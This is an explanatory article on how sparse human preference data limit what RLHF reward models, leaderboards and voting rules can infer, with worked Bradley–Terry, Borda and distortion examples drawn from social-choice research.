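# Incomplete evaluator coverage in human preference data for model training

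## What raters see and what is inferred from it

Human preference data are records of the choices people make between outputs of an AI model. Developers of large language models use these records to train a model towards answers that people like, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished models against one another. They infer what makes an answer good from people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for it. Most people can pick the better of two answers, and Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is far easier than writing a good one.

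A language model can answer a single prompt in an almost unlimited number of ways. A rater, a person who judges the outputs (a "voter" in voting theory, an "annotator" in many papers), usually sees two of those responses and seldom more than four. Most rated responses are seen by only one or a few raters. Coverage here means which responses, which pairs and which rater-response combinations people judged, and how often. It is incomplete in every preference data set, including the expensive ones, so a great deal has to be inferred.

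### From one choice to a score

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Suppose the developer samples two responses. Response A is secular and reminds the user that healing takes time; response B is religious and wishes the user strength through faith. One rater reads both and picks A. The data set now holds one comparison, made up of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. In some interfaces, raters also score how much better the chosen response is, though according to Lambert, the training step in Anthropic's early work reduced an eight-point scale to a win or loss. The label records only that the rater preferred A to B, and both responses could be poor.

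Most pipelines turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a single number r and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two numbers:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

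Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. These scores maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. Suppose ten raters compare A with B and seven choose A. Equal scores give a log-likelihood of 10 × log 0.5, or −6.93. The maximum is −6.11, reached when A's score exceeds B's by log(7/3), or about 0.85, because the model then predicts the observed 70% preference for A. With only the first rater's label, the log-likelihood would keep rising as the gap widened, so a single choice determines which response scores higher but not by how much.

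The same ten raters then compare B with response C, a list of practical steps. Six prefer B, which puts B ahead of C by log(6/4), or 0.41. The two gaps add up to 1.25, so the fitted model predicts that 78% of raters would prefer A to C. No rater has compared A with C, so this figure rests entirely on the assumption that everyone's choices depend on the same single number for each response.

RLHF needs scores for text that no rater has seen, so a neural network computes them. Lambert describes how developers add a small layer to a language model that converts its final internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. They run the chosen and rejected responses through this reward model and adjust its weights to lower −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the negative log-likelihood of the rater's choice. All prompts share these weights, so each label also changes the scores of responses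 to other prompts.

The language model is then trained to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this stage can magnify small errors in the scores. At the theoretical optimum, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × r), where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. With the gap of 0.85 and β equal to 1, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of 2.3. With β equal to 5, they grow by a factor of 69, which nearly eliminates the religious answer even though three of the ten raters preferred it.

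A leaderboard uses the same formula to score models. On Arena, a public platform, users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and a Bradley–Terry fit over all the votes gives each model one rating. That rating summarizes the model's answers to thousands of different prompts.

### Win rates and Borda scores

The win rate of response A over response B is the share of a rater population that prefers A to B. Halpern and colleagues write it as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B on a given prompt. It describes the population's preferences, so it has a value even if no one has collected the comparison.

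Suppose the ten raters are the whole population and each has a complete ranking in mind. Three rank the responses A, B, C; three rank them A, C, B; three rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B with a win rate of 0.7 and B beats C with 0.6, just as in the labels above. The win rate of A over C is 0.6, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit gave 0.78.

The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against the alternatives. A's score is the average of 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.65; B's is 0.45 and C's is 0.40. Voting theorists count points from ranked ballots instead. A first choice gets two points, a second choice one and a third choice none, which makes 13 points for A, 9 for B and 8 for C. Dividing these totals by 20 (ten raters times two opponents) gives the same scores.

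A response's average score depends on which comparisons raters see. If they had only seen A against B, A's measured score would be 0.70. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* mentions two ways coverage can become uneven in practice: a collection process may show some types of response, such as long or controversial ones, more often than others, and different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. This also matters for reward models, because under idealised conditions a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores.

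### Three kinds of coverage

The table shows a small collection with six raters and six responses to one prompt. Each rater made one comparison.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | won | lost | | | | |
| Rater 2 | lost | won | | | | |
| Rater 3 | | won | lost | | | |
| Rater 4 | | lost | won | | | |
| Rater 5 | | | | won | lost | |
| Rater 6 | | | | won | lost | |

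**Response coverage** is the share of responses that at least one rater judged, here five out of six. The table has no information about F, so any score for F must be inferred from its resemblance to the other responses.

**Pair coverage** is the share of possible pairs that raters compared. Six responses make 15 pairs, and the raters compared three of them. A and C are linked through B, but no comparison links D or E to the other responses, so adding 100 to both their scores would not change the prediction for any comparison in the table.

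**Rater-response coverage** is the share of filled cells, here 12 out of 36. The empty cells make it hard to tell how opinions on different pairs are related. Rater 2 chose B over A and rater 3 chose B over C, but neither judged the other's pair, so we don't know whether they share a taste. D won every comparison it was in, but only raters 5 and 6 judged it, and they judged nothing else. If they are also the only raters from their country, we can't separate the quality of D from the taste of that country.

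Spending money on one kind of coverage does not necessarily improve the others. For example, a hundred new raters comparing A and B would fill 200 cells, but the number of compared pairs would stay at three.

Real data sets contain a much smaller share of the possible ratings than this example does. The last column of the table below shows the number of people who judged a typical response divided by the number of raters in the whole data set.

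| Data set | Responses per prompt | Raters per prompt | Raters in total | Share of raters who judged a given response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 2 | 1 | 115 | 0.9% |
| PRISM | up to 4, then 2 | 1 | 1,500 | 0.07% |
| Community Alignment | 4 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 3,603 | about 0.3% where ten raters overlap |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | 3 to 5 | over 6,400 | under 0.1% |
| CoVal | 4 | 16.7 on average | about 1,000 | 1.7% |

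HH is Anthropic's early data set on helpfulness and harmlessness. The counts of its raters come from Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment at Meta. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, describes PRISM, in which every participant wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same responses. Participants rated up to four answers from different models in the first turn of a conversation and two from the winning model in each later turn. The data are far less sparse if the candidates being compared are models rather than responses, because the average participant saw answers from about 14 of the 21 models.

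The number of comparisons per rater also varies between data sets. The median rater made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI data set (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), each participant saw up to 20 prompts and ranked four completions for each, which yields six pairwise comparisons per prompt.

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent judgements for each pair of responses, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. The released set contains the 40,476 pairs that remained. Agreement in it is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), which the researchers attribute partly to the filtering. This suits a developer who regards disagreement as error, but it makes the set a poor guide to how much people really differ.

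All five datasets are public. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline. Outsiders cannot check whether the private data used to train commercial models are denser.

### Bias and instability

Sparse data can make results biased or unstable, and these problems call for different remedies. Bias is an error that remains however many labels the same design produces, while instability means that the result changes when a few labels, raters or candidates are added or removed.

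The prediction for A against C was biased. Adding ten thousand raters from the same population, all assigned to A–B and B–C, would make the 78% estimate more precise but leave it 18 points above the true value. Correcting the bias requires raters to compare A with C directly.

Missing candidate responses cause a bias that is harder to notice, because no label in the data set contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models to the same everyday prompts. In English, the values the models expressed covered only 41% of individual preference scores. Among sets of four responses sampled in the usual way, only 15% contained at least one that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained at least one that leaned towards economic and physical security. In most such sets, a rater with those values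 cannot choose a response that reflects them. Asking one model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

The difference also affected training. Models fine-tuned on conventionally sampled responses moved towards a target value barely more than chance, while those fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses beat the original model in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge both labelled the responses and scored the results, so the experiment is evidence of what a model can learn from the candidate responses, but little evidence of how human raters would have labelled them.

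More labels can make a win rate more stable, but when each rater always favours the same style, the extra labels must come from new raters. If ten independent raters split seven to three, the win rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and two of the seven changing their minds would produce a tie. With a thousand independent raters and the same split, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. But if the thousand labels come from ten people who each judge a hundred similar pairs, with seven always favouring one style and three the other, removing one person moves the win rate from 70% to 67% or 78%, just as it would if each had given a single label.

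An inferred score also depends on which candidates are compared. A's Borda score is 0.70 when the pool contains only A and B, but 0.65 when C is added, even though no rater has changed their opinion. Collecting more labels improves the estimate of each score but doesn't remove the difference between them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of CoVal. Their observations depend on who took part and which prompts they included, and generalizing the results would require both more data and better sampling.

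### How the setting differs from an election

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has many results on combining the judgements of people who disagree, but few of them transfer directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two settings point by point.

In the standard model of an election, the candidates are fixed and finite, the voters are fixed, and each voter typically ranks all the candidates. In preference training, an alternative is a prompt together with a response, and raters see only samples from an infinite space of these. The raters may not represent the population that the model will serve. Each judges a small subset of the alternatives, and nothing guarantees which rater judges which. An election produces a winner or a short list of winners, whereas a reward model must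 score any alternative, including those no rater has seen.

Halpern and colleagues distinguish three ways in which results must generalize: from judged responses to unseen ones, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a wider public. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a reward model could predict its own raters' choices on new prompts very accurately and still mispredict what the wider public wants.

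This changes the usual tests of a voting rule. Dai and Fleisig see no clear use for a rule against ties when the aim is no longer to pick a single winner. Unanimity, the requirement that an option everyone prefers should rank first, still applies but is stricter, because it now has to hold for responses and raters absent from the training data. They also divide the task into generalising from the available judgements and combining judgements that conflict. They argue that RLHF research has worked almost exclusively on generalising, which is reasonable only if raters do not meaningfully disagree.

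Voting theory has a setting partway between the two, in which the list of candidates is fixed but each voter ranks only a few of them.

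## What can be decided when each rater ranks only a few outputs

Anyone collecting preference data this way must first decide what makes a response the best for the raters as a group. It could be the response that is the favorite of more raters than any other, the one with the highest average win rate, or the one that wins a majority vote against every other response. These can be three different responses. Partial ballots, in which each rater ranks only some of the candidates, can reveal the highest average win rate and the majority winner, but not which response is the most common favorite.

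The table lists six voting rules for m candidates. The last column shows how many candidates each rater must rank for the data to determine the winner, assuming unlimited raters.

| Voting rule | Who wins | Candidates each rater must rank |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | the candidate with the highest Borda score | 2 |
| Copeland | the candidate that wins the most head-to-head majority votes | 2 |
| Minimax | the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad | 2 |
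| Plurality | the candidate with the most first places | all m |
| Single transferable vote (STV) | the last candidate left after repeatedly removing the one with the fewest first places and passing its ballots to their next choice | all m |
| Harmonic rule | the candidate with the most points, where a first place earns 1, a second 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on | all m |

Copeland and Minimax are Condorcet-consistent: if one candidate beats every other by a majority (a Condorcet winner), they elect it.

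Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, study the limits of partial ballots in an idealised model. Every member of a population has a complete ranking of the m candidates. The designer picks a subset of at most t candidates and learns exactly what share of the population holds each possible order of them. The designer can repeat this without limit, using earlier answers to choose the next subset. With t = 2, the designer can learn only the win rate of each pair.

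An unlimited number of raters would give a designer the exact shares. If two populations give the same answers for every subset but have different winners, the winner is not identifiable, meaning that no number of labels of this kind would determine it.

### Populations that pairwise comparisons cannot tell apart

Even with only three candidates, pairwise win rates don't determine which ones are raters' favourites. Suppose half the raters in one population hold a ≻ b ≻ c and half hold c ≻ b ≻ a, where a ≻ b means that the rater prefers a to b. In another population, half hold b ≻ a ≻ c and half hold c ≻ a ≻ b. Every pairwise win rate is 1/2 in both populations, because each consists of a ranking and its exact reverse. But the candidate that no rater ranks first is b in the first population and a in the second.

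Every rater in the first population ranks b second, while in the second population half rank it first and half rank it last. A developer might well want to treat an inoffensive response differently from a divisive one, but the pairwise comparisons are the same in both populations.

These two populations do not quite prove that the plurality winner cannot be identified. Candidate c ties for the most first places in both, so a procedure that always returned c would be right each time. That procedure fails on a third population, split evenly between a ≻ c ≻ b and b ≻ c ≻ a, where the win rates are also all 1/2 but c has no first places.

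Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz then mix such populations so that each candidate is the sole winner of one mixture. In the mixture for a, a quarter of the raters hold each of a ≻ b ≻ c, a ≻ c ≻ b, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ b ≻ a. Half the raters put a first, a quarter put b first and a quarter put c first, but every win rate is still 1/2. Swapping a with b or c gives the other two mixtures. Any procedure receives the same data from all three mixtures, so it must name each candidate with the same probability in all three. In at least one of them, it names the true winner with probability 1/3 or less, which is no better than a random guess.

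Larger subsets do not remove the obstacle. For every t below m, including t = m − 1, no procedure can guarantee to find the plurality winner with probability above 1/m. The proof uses a population in which a and b are always next to each other in the ranking:

1. For each of the other candidates, a coin flip decides whether it goes above or below the pair. The candidates on each side are in random order.
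2. If the number of candidates above the pair is even, a comes before b. If it is odd, b comes before a.
3. Candidate a therefore comes first whenever nothing is above the pair, because zero is even, and b never comes first.

Suppose that raters rank all the candidates except one. If the missing candidate is a or b, the data do not show which of the two was ahead. If it is any other candidate, it was equally likely to be above or below the pair, so the true number of candidates above the pair is as likely to be odd as even. a precedes b in exactly half of these rankings, whatever else the ranking looks like. Swapping a and b throughout the population would change none of the raters' answers but would give a's first places to b.

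When each rater ranks all but one of the outputs (t = m − 1), this matters little in practice. Candidate a comes first with probability 1/2^(m−2), or one in 256 with ten candidates, so the proof depends on populations that are nearly tied. When each rater compares only two outputs, the hidden difference can be very large. Suppose half the raters put response x first, half put it last, and all of them order nine other responses at random. Then x has 50% of the first places and each of the others has under 6%, but every pairwise win rate is 1/2, as it would be if all ten responses were equally popular.

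STV also fails for every t below m. For example, three equal groups of raters might hold a ≻ c ≻ b, b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a. Each candidate has exactly a third of the first places, and the first elimination determines the winner. If a is eliminated first, its ballots pass to c, which wins. If b is eliminated first, a wins, and if c is, b wins. The proof adds a small share of raters who leave one candidate with slightly fewer first places than the others, in a way that incomplete rankings do not reveal.

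### The complete list of computable scoring rules

Plurality, Borda and the harmonic rule are positional scoring rules, which give a candidate a fixed number of points for its rank on each ballot. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz identify every such rule that can be computed from rankings of subsets of t candidates.

Consider a candidate that a rater ranks j-th out of m. It comes k-th in a subset of size t if the subset contains k − 1 of the j − 1 candidates above it and t − k of the m − j candidates below it. The number of such subsets is

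α(j) = C(j − 1, k − 1) × C(m − j, t − k),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Counting how often a candidate comes k-th across all subsets therefore gives its score under a rule that awards α(j) points for rank j. There is one such rule for each k from 1 to t. A designer can also compute any weighted sum of these rules, and the theorem proves that there are no others. For every other scoring rule, no procedure can guarantee a probability of success above 1/m.

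With four candidates and subsets of three, counting first places gives (3, 1, 0, 0) points, listed from a rater's favourite to their least favourite. The favourite wins all three subsets that contain it, and the second favourite wins only the subset without the favourite. Counting second places gives (0, 2, 2, 0), and counting third places gives (0, 0, 1, 3). No weighted sum of these three vectors equals (1, 0, 0, 0), the points given by plurality.

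For longer lists, a quicker test is to check whether the points are a polynomial in the rank j of degree at most t − 1. This works because each α(j) is a polynomial of degree t − 1, and together they generate all polynomials up to that degree. Pairs therefore support only points that change by equal steps from one rank to the next, which is the Borda count (or its reverse). Subsets of three also support points that follow a parabola. Plurality gives points only to the first rank, so its polynomial has m − 1 zeros and degree at least m − 1, which requires t = m.

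### Asking for favourites or edits

Plurality is easy to decide if voters can instead be asked for their favourite among all m candidates, because one answer from each voter is enough. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (Shah and Yu, 2026) studies a procedure that starts with this question, then asks for the next favourite, and so on. No method can be certain of the plurality winner before about half the voters have answered, because the rest might all share another favourite, so asking everyone takes at most twice the minimum number of questions.

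Other rules need more questions of this type. For Borda, the best algorithm that Shah and Yu found uses at most about √m times the minimum number of questions, and for Condorcet-consistent rules they prove that the worst-case multiple grows in proportion to m. Asking for favourites therefore takes few questions to find a plurality winner but many to find a majority winner, while the reverse is true of pairwise comparisons. Counting questions also leaves out the reading that each one requires. Voters in a political election may already know the candidates, but a rater has to read all 50 responses to name a favourite among them.

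Raters' edits can also determine the plurality winner. *Computing Voting Rules with Improvement Feedback* (Micha and Varsamis, 2025) models a rater who receives one candidate and returns another that they rank up to t places higher, much as a user might revise a language model's draft. A rater returns the candidate unchanged only when it is already their favourite, so the share of raters who do this equals the candidate's share of first places, which is what plurality compares.

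The same data do not determine the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner. If t is at most m/2 − 2, then for almost every pattern of edits, no procedure can guarantee naming the Condorcet winner with probability above 1/m. In simulations, however, edits sometimes identified Borda and Copeland winners more efficiently than pairwise comparisons did. The plurality result also assumes that raters stop editing only when no other candidate is better. Real users may stop because a draft is good enough, which would inflate that draft's count of first places.

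### How many subsets the raters must cover

A scoring rule that can be computed from small subsets may still require many of them. Let t* be the smallest subset size from which the rule can be computed, which is 2 for Borda. To be certain of the winner in every case, a deterministic procedure that uses subsets of size t from m candidates must include every group of t* candidates in at least one subset. This takes at least C(m, t*) / C(t, t*) subsets.

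Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, and a designer who wants to be certain of the Borda winner must cover all of them. With subsets of two, that takes 1,225 subsets. A subset of five covers ten pairs, so at least 123 are needed, and a subset of eight covers 28 pairs, so at least 44 are needed. Each subset also needs enough raters to measure its win rates accurately.

Choosing the subsets at random does not avoid this requirement. A randomised procedure that queries half of the 1,225 pairs finds the Borda winner with probability at most 52% in the worst case. With three candidates, the highest possible worst-case probability is 1/3 after one pair and 1/2 after two.

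Finding a Condorcet winner takes far fewer comparisons. The designer can run a knockout tournament, in which the majority winner of each pair advances, and then compare the champion with every candidate it has not met. For 50 candidates, this requires votes on at most 93 pairs. If the champion loses any of these votes, there is no Condorcet winner.

### Random subsets against lists of favourites

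These limits concern certainty in the worst case, but designers usually have a limited number of raters and would accept a response close to the best. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2020) compares two ways to collect partial ballots under those conditions. Voters rank either a random subset of t candidates or their own t favourites (a truncated ballot).

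The random-subset algorithm gives α₁ points to the candidate that a voter ranks first in the subset, α₂ to the second and so on. It averages each candidate's points over the voters who ranked it, then multiplies by the number of voters n. The expected result is the candidate's score under a rule that gives rank p

λ(p) = [1 / C(m − 1, t − 1)] × Σᵢ αᵢ × C(p − 1, i − 1) × C(m − p, t − i) points.

The sum contains the subset counts from the complete list of computable rules, and the division turns them into probabilities. When t = 2 and a win earns one point and a loss earns none, the formula reduces to (m − p)/(m − 1), the share of the other candidates that the voter ranks below this one. The average over all voters is therefore the Borda score.

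Larger subsets change how candidates are scored as well as how much data is collected. Suppose there are 50 candidates and raters pick only the best of each subset. With pairs, a candidate that a rater ranks tenth gets 82% as many points as the rater's favourite, and one ranked 25th gets 51%. With groups of four, the figures are 54% and 12%. Switching from pairs to groups of four therefore favours responses that some raters like very much over responses that most raters find acceptable.

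Designers can also choose the points to approximate a rule they cannot compute exactly. For 50 candidates and subsets of five, Bentert and Skowron found points that come within 0.15 of the harmonic rule at every rank. The largest gap falls to 0.03 with subsets of ten and 0.0003 with subsets of 20.

They also bound the sampling error. If S is a candidate's true total score, the probability that the estimate is off by a fraction ε or more is at most

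2 × exp(−ε² × t × S / (6 × m × α₁)).

If each voter compares two of 21 candidates, and a candidate wins half its comparisons, the formula requires about 96,000 voters to keep the error below 10% with 99.9% confidence. This is very cautious, because treating the comparisons as independent coin flips gives about 11,000. Even 11,000 is large, because only two in 21 voters judge any given candidate.

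Finding a good winner takes fewer voters than measuring every score accurately. Bentert and Skowron simulated elections with 50 candidates, up to 1,000 voters and t equal to 2, 5 or 8, running each combination 500 times. They measured the elected candidate's true score as a fraction of the highest true score. For Borda, random subsets clearly beat truncated ballots when voters and candidates had positions on a line and when voters fell into three groups with different typical rankings. Truncated ballots did better only when every ranking was equally likely. In that case all candidates have similar scores, so the choice between them matters least.

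Lists of favourites can mislead when voters and candidates are placed along a line and each voter prefers the nearest candidates. A candidate with few close neighbours appears on many short lists, even if it is far from most voters. Random comparisons between a central and an extreme candidate do show which of them more voters prefer.

When each voter compared two randomly chosen candidates, a few hundred voters were usually enough to elect a candidate whose Borda score was close to the best. Three hundred voters can cover at most a quarter of the 1,225 pairs, far too few to be certain of the winner. The findings are compatible because the simulations measure how good the elected candidate is, not how often it is the exact winner.

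Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020), in *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, are more optimistic about lists of favourites. They measured how often short lists produce the same winner as complete rankings. The table gives the success rates for seven candidates and 500 voters, from 1,000 simulated elections per setting. Under "some agreement", voters' rankings scatter widely around one shared ranking, and under "no agreement" every ranking is equally likely.

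| Rule | One favourite, some agreement | One favourite, no agreement | Two favourites, some agreement | Two favourites, no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 77.1% | 39.7% | 87.3% | 58.4% |
| Copeland | 72.6% | 31.9% | 83.8% | 42.5% |
| Minimax | 74.8% | 39.1% | 86.9% | 52.5% |
| STV | 76.3% | 46.8% | 84.6% | 58.5% |
| Harmonic | 86.3% | 73.7% | 95.2% | 85.9% |

Every success rate in this setting reached 100% when voters' rankings were close to the shared ranking. Another test used real ballots from the Dublin North constituency in 2002, which had 12 candidates. With only the top three choices from samples of 50 voters, the harmonic winner was identified correctly 92% of the time, the STV winner 82% of the time, and the winners under the other rules about 75% of the time.

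If each voter names one favourite, the elected candidate is the plurality winner, so the first two columns also show how often plurality agrees with each of the other rules. The choice of rule matters a great deal unless raters broadly agree. Ayadi and colleagues simulated voters who share one underlying ranking and differ from it only by chance. Bentert and Skowron's simulations include groups with opposed tastes, and there short lists did worse at finding a good Borda winner. Raters with different values are more like these opposed groups.

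Truncated ballots also give weak guarantees if voters could have ranked the unlisted candidates in any order. For Borda, when each voter lists t of m candidates, the guaranteed fraction of the best score is roughly t/m, or 4% when voters list two of 50.

### Why Minimax needs larger subsets

Pairwise win rates determine the Minimax winner, so having each rater rank only two candidates is enough if there are unlimited raters. With a limited number, Minimax is much less stable than Borda. A Borda score averages over all opponents, so every comparison involving a candidate helps to estimate its score. A Minimax score depends on the candidate's worst result, so each of its win rates has to be estimated accurately.

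A rater who ranks t candidates chosen at random from m judges a given candidate with probability t/m, but compares a given pair with probability t(t − 1)/(m(m − 1)). With 1,000 raters and 50 candidates, an average of 20t raters judge each candidate and about 0.41t(t − 1) compare each pair.

| Subset size | Raters who judge a given candidate | Raters who compare a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.8 |
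| 5 | 100 | 8 |
| 8 | 160 | 23 |

When each rater ranks only two candidates, most pairs that are compared at all are compared only once or twice. Almost every candidate loses its only comparison with some opponent, so its estimated Minimax score is zero. Bentert and Skowron's error bounds show the same difference between methods, with t/m in the exponent for scoring rules and (t/m)² for Minimax.

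In simulations with 50 candidates and around a thousand voters, the Minimax rule gave good results when each voter ranked a random subset of t = 8 candidates. Truncated ballots usually did better than random subsets for this rule, but they did much worse when voters and candidates had positions on a line.

Eight full-length answers are a lot for one person to read and rank, so shortening the list of candidates is often more practical. If 1,000 raters each rank four of ten candidates, about 133 of them compare any given pair.

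### From a fixed list to sampled responses

All of these theorems assume a fixed list of m candidates, which sampled responses do not have, but the impossibility results still apply. A model that can give only m different responses is a special case, so a method that always found the raters' favourite among sampled responses would also work for a fixed list, and no method does.

The counts of subsets do not apply to an unlimited set of outputs, because raters cannot cover every pair. The error bound is also of little use for most training data, because it applies to a candidate that many raters have judged. In a data set like HH, each response has only a single win or loss, and any finer score has to come from a reward model.

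Some preference data do have a fixed list of outputs. CoVal's participants rank the same four completions of a prompt, so their rankings are complete ballots for a four-candidate election. A developer can apply any rule in the table to them, but the result applies only to those four completions.

An arena has a fixed list of models at any given time. Each combination of user and prompt can be treated as one voter, who would have some ranking of all the models' answers but compares only two. Under ideal conditions, these votes determine every model's average win rate. They cannot determine which model most often gives the best answer (the plurality winner), because that depends on how often each model ranks first among all of them.

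The Borda result also applies to sampled responses, with a small change of definition. For each rater, let q be the probability that they prefer response c to a response drawn at random from the model. The average of q over all raters is c's Borda score against the model's output, and we can estimate it by comparing c with random draws, without a list of candidates. If raters instead pick the best of t responses, c beats t − 1 independent draws with probability q^(t−1), so the data give the average of q^(t−1) over raters.

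Groups of three can therefore reveal disagreement among raters that does not show up in pairs. Suppose every rater places one response in the middle of the model's range, so its q is 0.5 for everyone. Half the raters love another response and half hate it, so its q is close to 1 for the first half and close to 0 for the second. Both responses win half of their pairwise comparisons against random opponents. In groups of three, the middling response comes first 25% of the time and the divisive one about 50%. Pairs can provide the same information if one rater compares the response with two different opponents and the data set records that the same person made both judgements.

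## How many judgements to take from each rater

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare the religious and the secular response from the opening example, and 500 choose each one. It may be that nobody has a real preference and everyone picked at random, or that half the raters strongly want a religious answer and the other half a secular one. If each rater makes one comparison and the data set does not record who made it, the two populations produce the same data, however many raters take part.

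A developer needs to know whether users are indifferent between two responses or divided over them. Indifferent users will accept either response, but any single response would disappoint half of a divided population, so in that case the model should perhaps ask what the user wants. The developer can distinguish the two cases by collecting a second judgement from the same person.

### Asking the same question twice

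*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) defines a measure of lasting disagreement, τ. It scores a choice of one response as +1 and a choice of the other as −1. τ is the variance between raters of the average score each would have if asked the same question many times. It is 0 if everyone picks at random, and 1 if half the raters always choose one response and half always choose the other. With only one anonymous choice per rater, a win rate of 50% is compatible with any τ from 0 to 1, and a win rate of 70% with any τ from 0 to 0.84.

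τ can be measured from repeated answers because it is exactly twice the difference between how often two raters disagree and how often one rater contradicts themselves. Among indifferent raters, both rates are 50%, so τ is 0. In a divided population, two raters still disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves, so the difference is 50 percentage points and τ is 1.

The formula assumes that a rater answers independently each time. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will appear to have a firm preference, so it makes sense to leave time before the repeat and swap the order of the responses. Repeats also don't distinguish raters who waver from raters who consider the responses equal but have to pick one. Offering a "no preference" option shows how many raters are in the second group.

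Only some raters need to answer a question more than once. For a single pair with a win rate near 50%, about 170 repeats would usually measure τ to within 0.15. Saravanan and colleagues prove that about 1,560 repeats and 6,230 single labels are enough to reach the same accuracy with 95% confidence in any population, though they tested their method only on simulated data. A designer with many pairs can spread the repeats across them and estimate the average τ, as long as at least two raters judge each pair.

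### Why win rates hide average utility

Firm preferences can still be strong or weak. Utility measures how much a rater values a response, and many designers want to find the response with the highest average utility. In the table below, each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry model and chooses A over B with probability σ(4.6 × (utility of A − utility of B)).

| Group | Share of raters | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
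|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefer A | 18.7% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| Slightly prefer B | 81.3% | 0 | 0.1 | 39% |
| Whole population | 100% | 0.187 on average | 0.081 on average | 50% |

A has 2.3 times the average utility of B, but the win rate is 50%. Swapping A and B throughout the table would give the same win rate, so the data do not show which response is better on average.

The cause is the shape of the curve linking utility to choice. A utility difference of 0.1 moves the chance of choosing a response 11 points away from 50%. A difference ten times as large moves it only 49 points, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Strong preferences therefore count for too little. Halpern and colleagues point out that win rates reliably identify the response with the highest average utility only if the link is a straight line.

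All this assumes that we can compare the strength of one person's preference with another's. Someone who rejects such comparisons and gives every rater an equal vote would call the result a tie and see nothing missing from the data.

### What one comparison per rater can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as distortion. This is the worst-case ratio, over all populations and with unlimited raters, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the outcome a method chooses. A method with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half the best achievable average utility.

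Their model has a fixed list of responses to one prompt, and every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Both responses in a pair come independently from the same distribution. A rater chooses x over y with probability σ(β × (utility of x − utility of y)), where β describes how reliably raters choose the response they value more. (This is not the β that set the strength of training earlier.) If raters choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, β is log 99, or about 4.6.

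With one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The proof extends the example in the table to a long list of responses. A small minority gives one special response a utility of 1 and the others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and all the others the same tiny utility. With the right group sizes, every win rate is 50%, so a method can only guess which response is special, and on a long list it will almost always guess wrong.

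| How often raters pick a worthless response over an ideal one | β | Best possible distortion | Upper bound for standard training with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12.0 |

The worst-case loss increases as raters become more consistent. Raters who sometimes pick the response they like less make this mistake more often when the difference is small, so their choices give some information about how strong the preference is. This information is lost when raters always pick the response they prefer. In older models with such raters, the worst-case loss grows with the number of candidates.

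The lower bound applies to every method when each rater makes one comparison. If raters make two or more, it applies only to methods that seldom choose a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. Most common voting rules have this property, and many people would want it. But in a slightly adjusted version of the example, the special response narrowly loses all its majority votes and still has the highest average utility. To benefit from extra judgements here, a method has to use the links between them and overrule the majority.

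Standard preference training does worse than the best possible method. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training ends at the response with the highest Borda score. The last column of the table, which is the square of the column before it, limits how bad this can be. For large β, the distortion is at least about β, twice the best possible value. The top model on a leaderboard that uses a Bradley–Terry fit could also have a much lower average utility than another model on the list.

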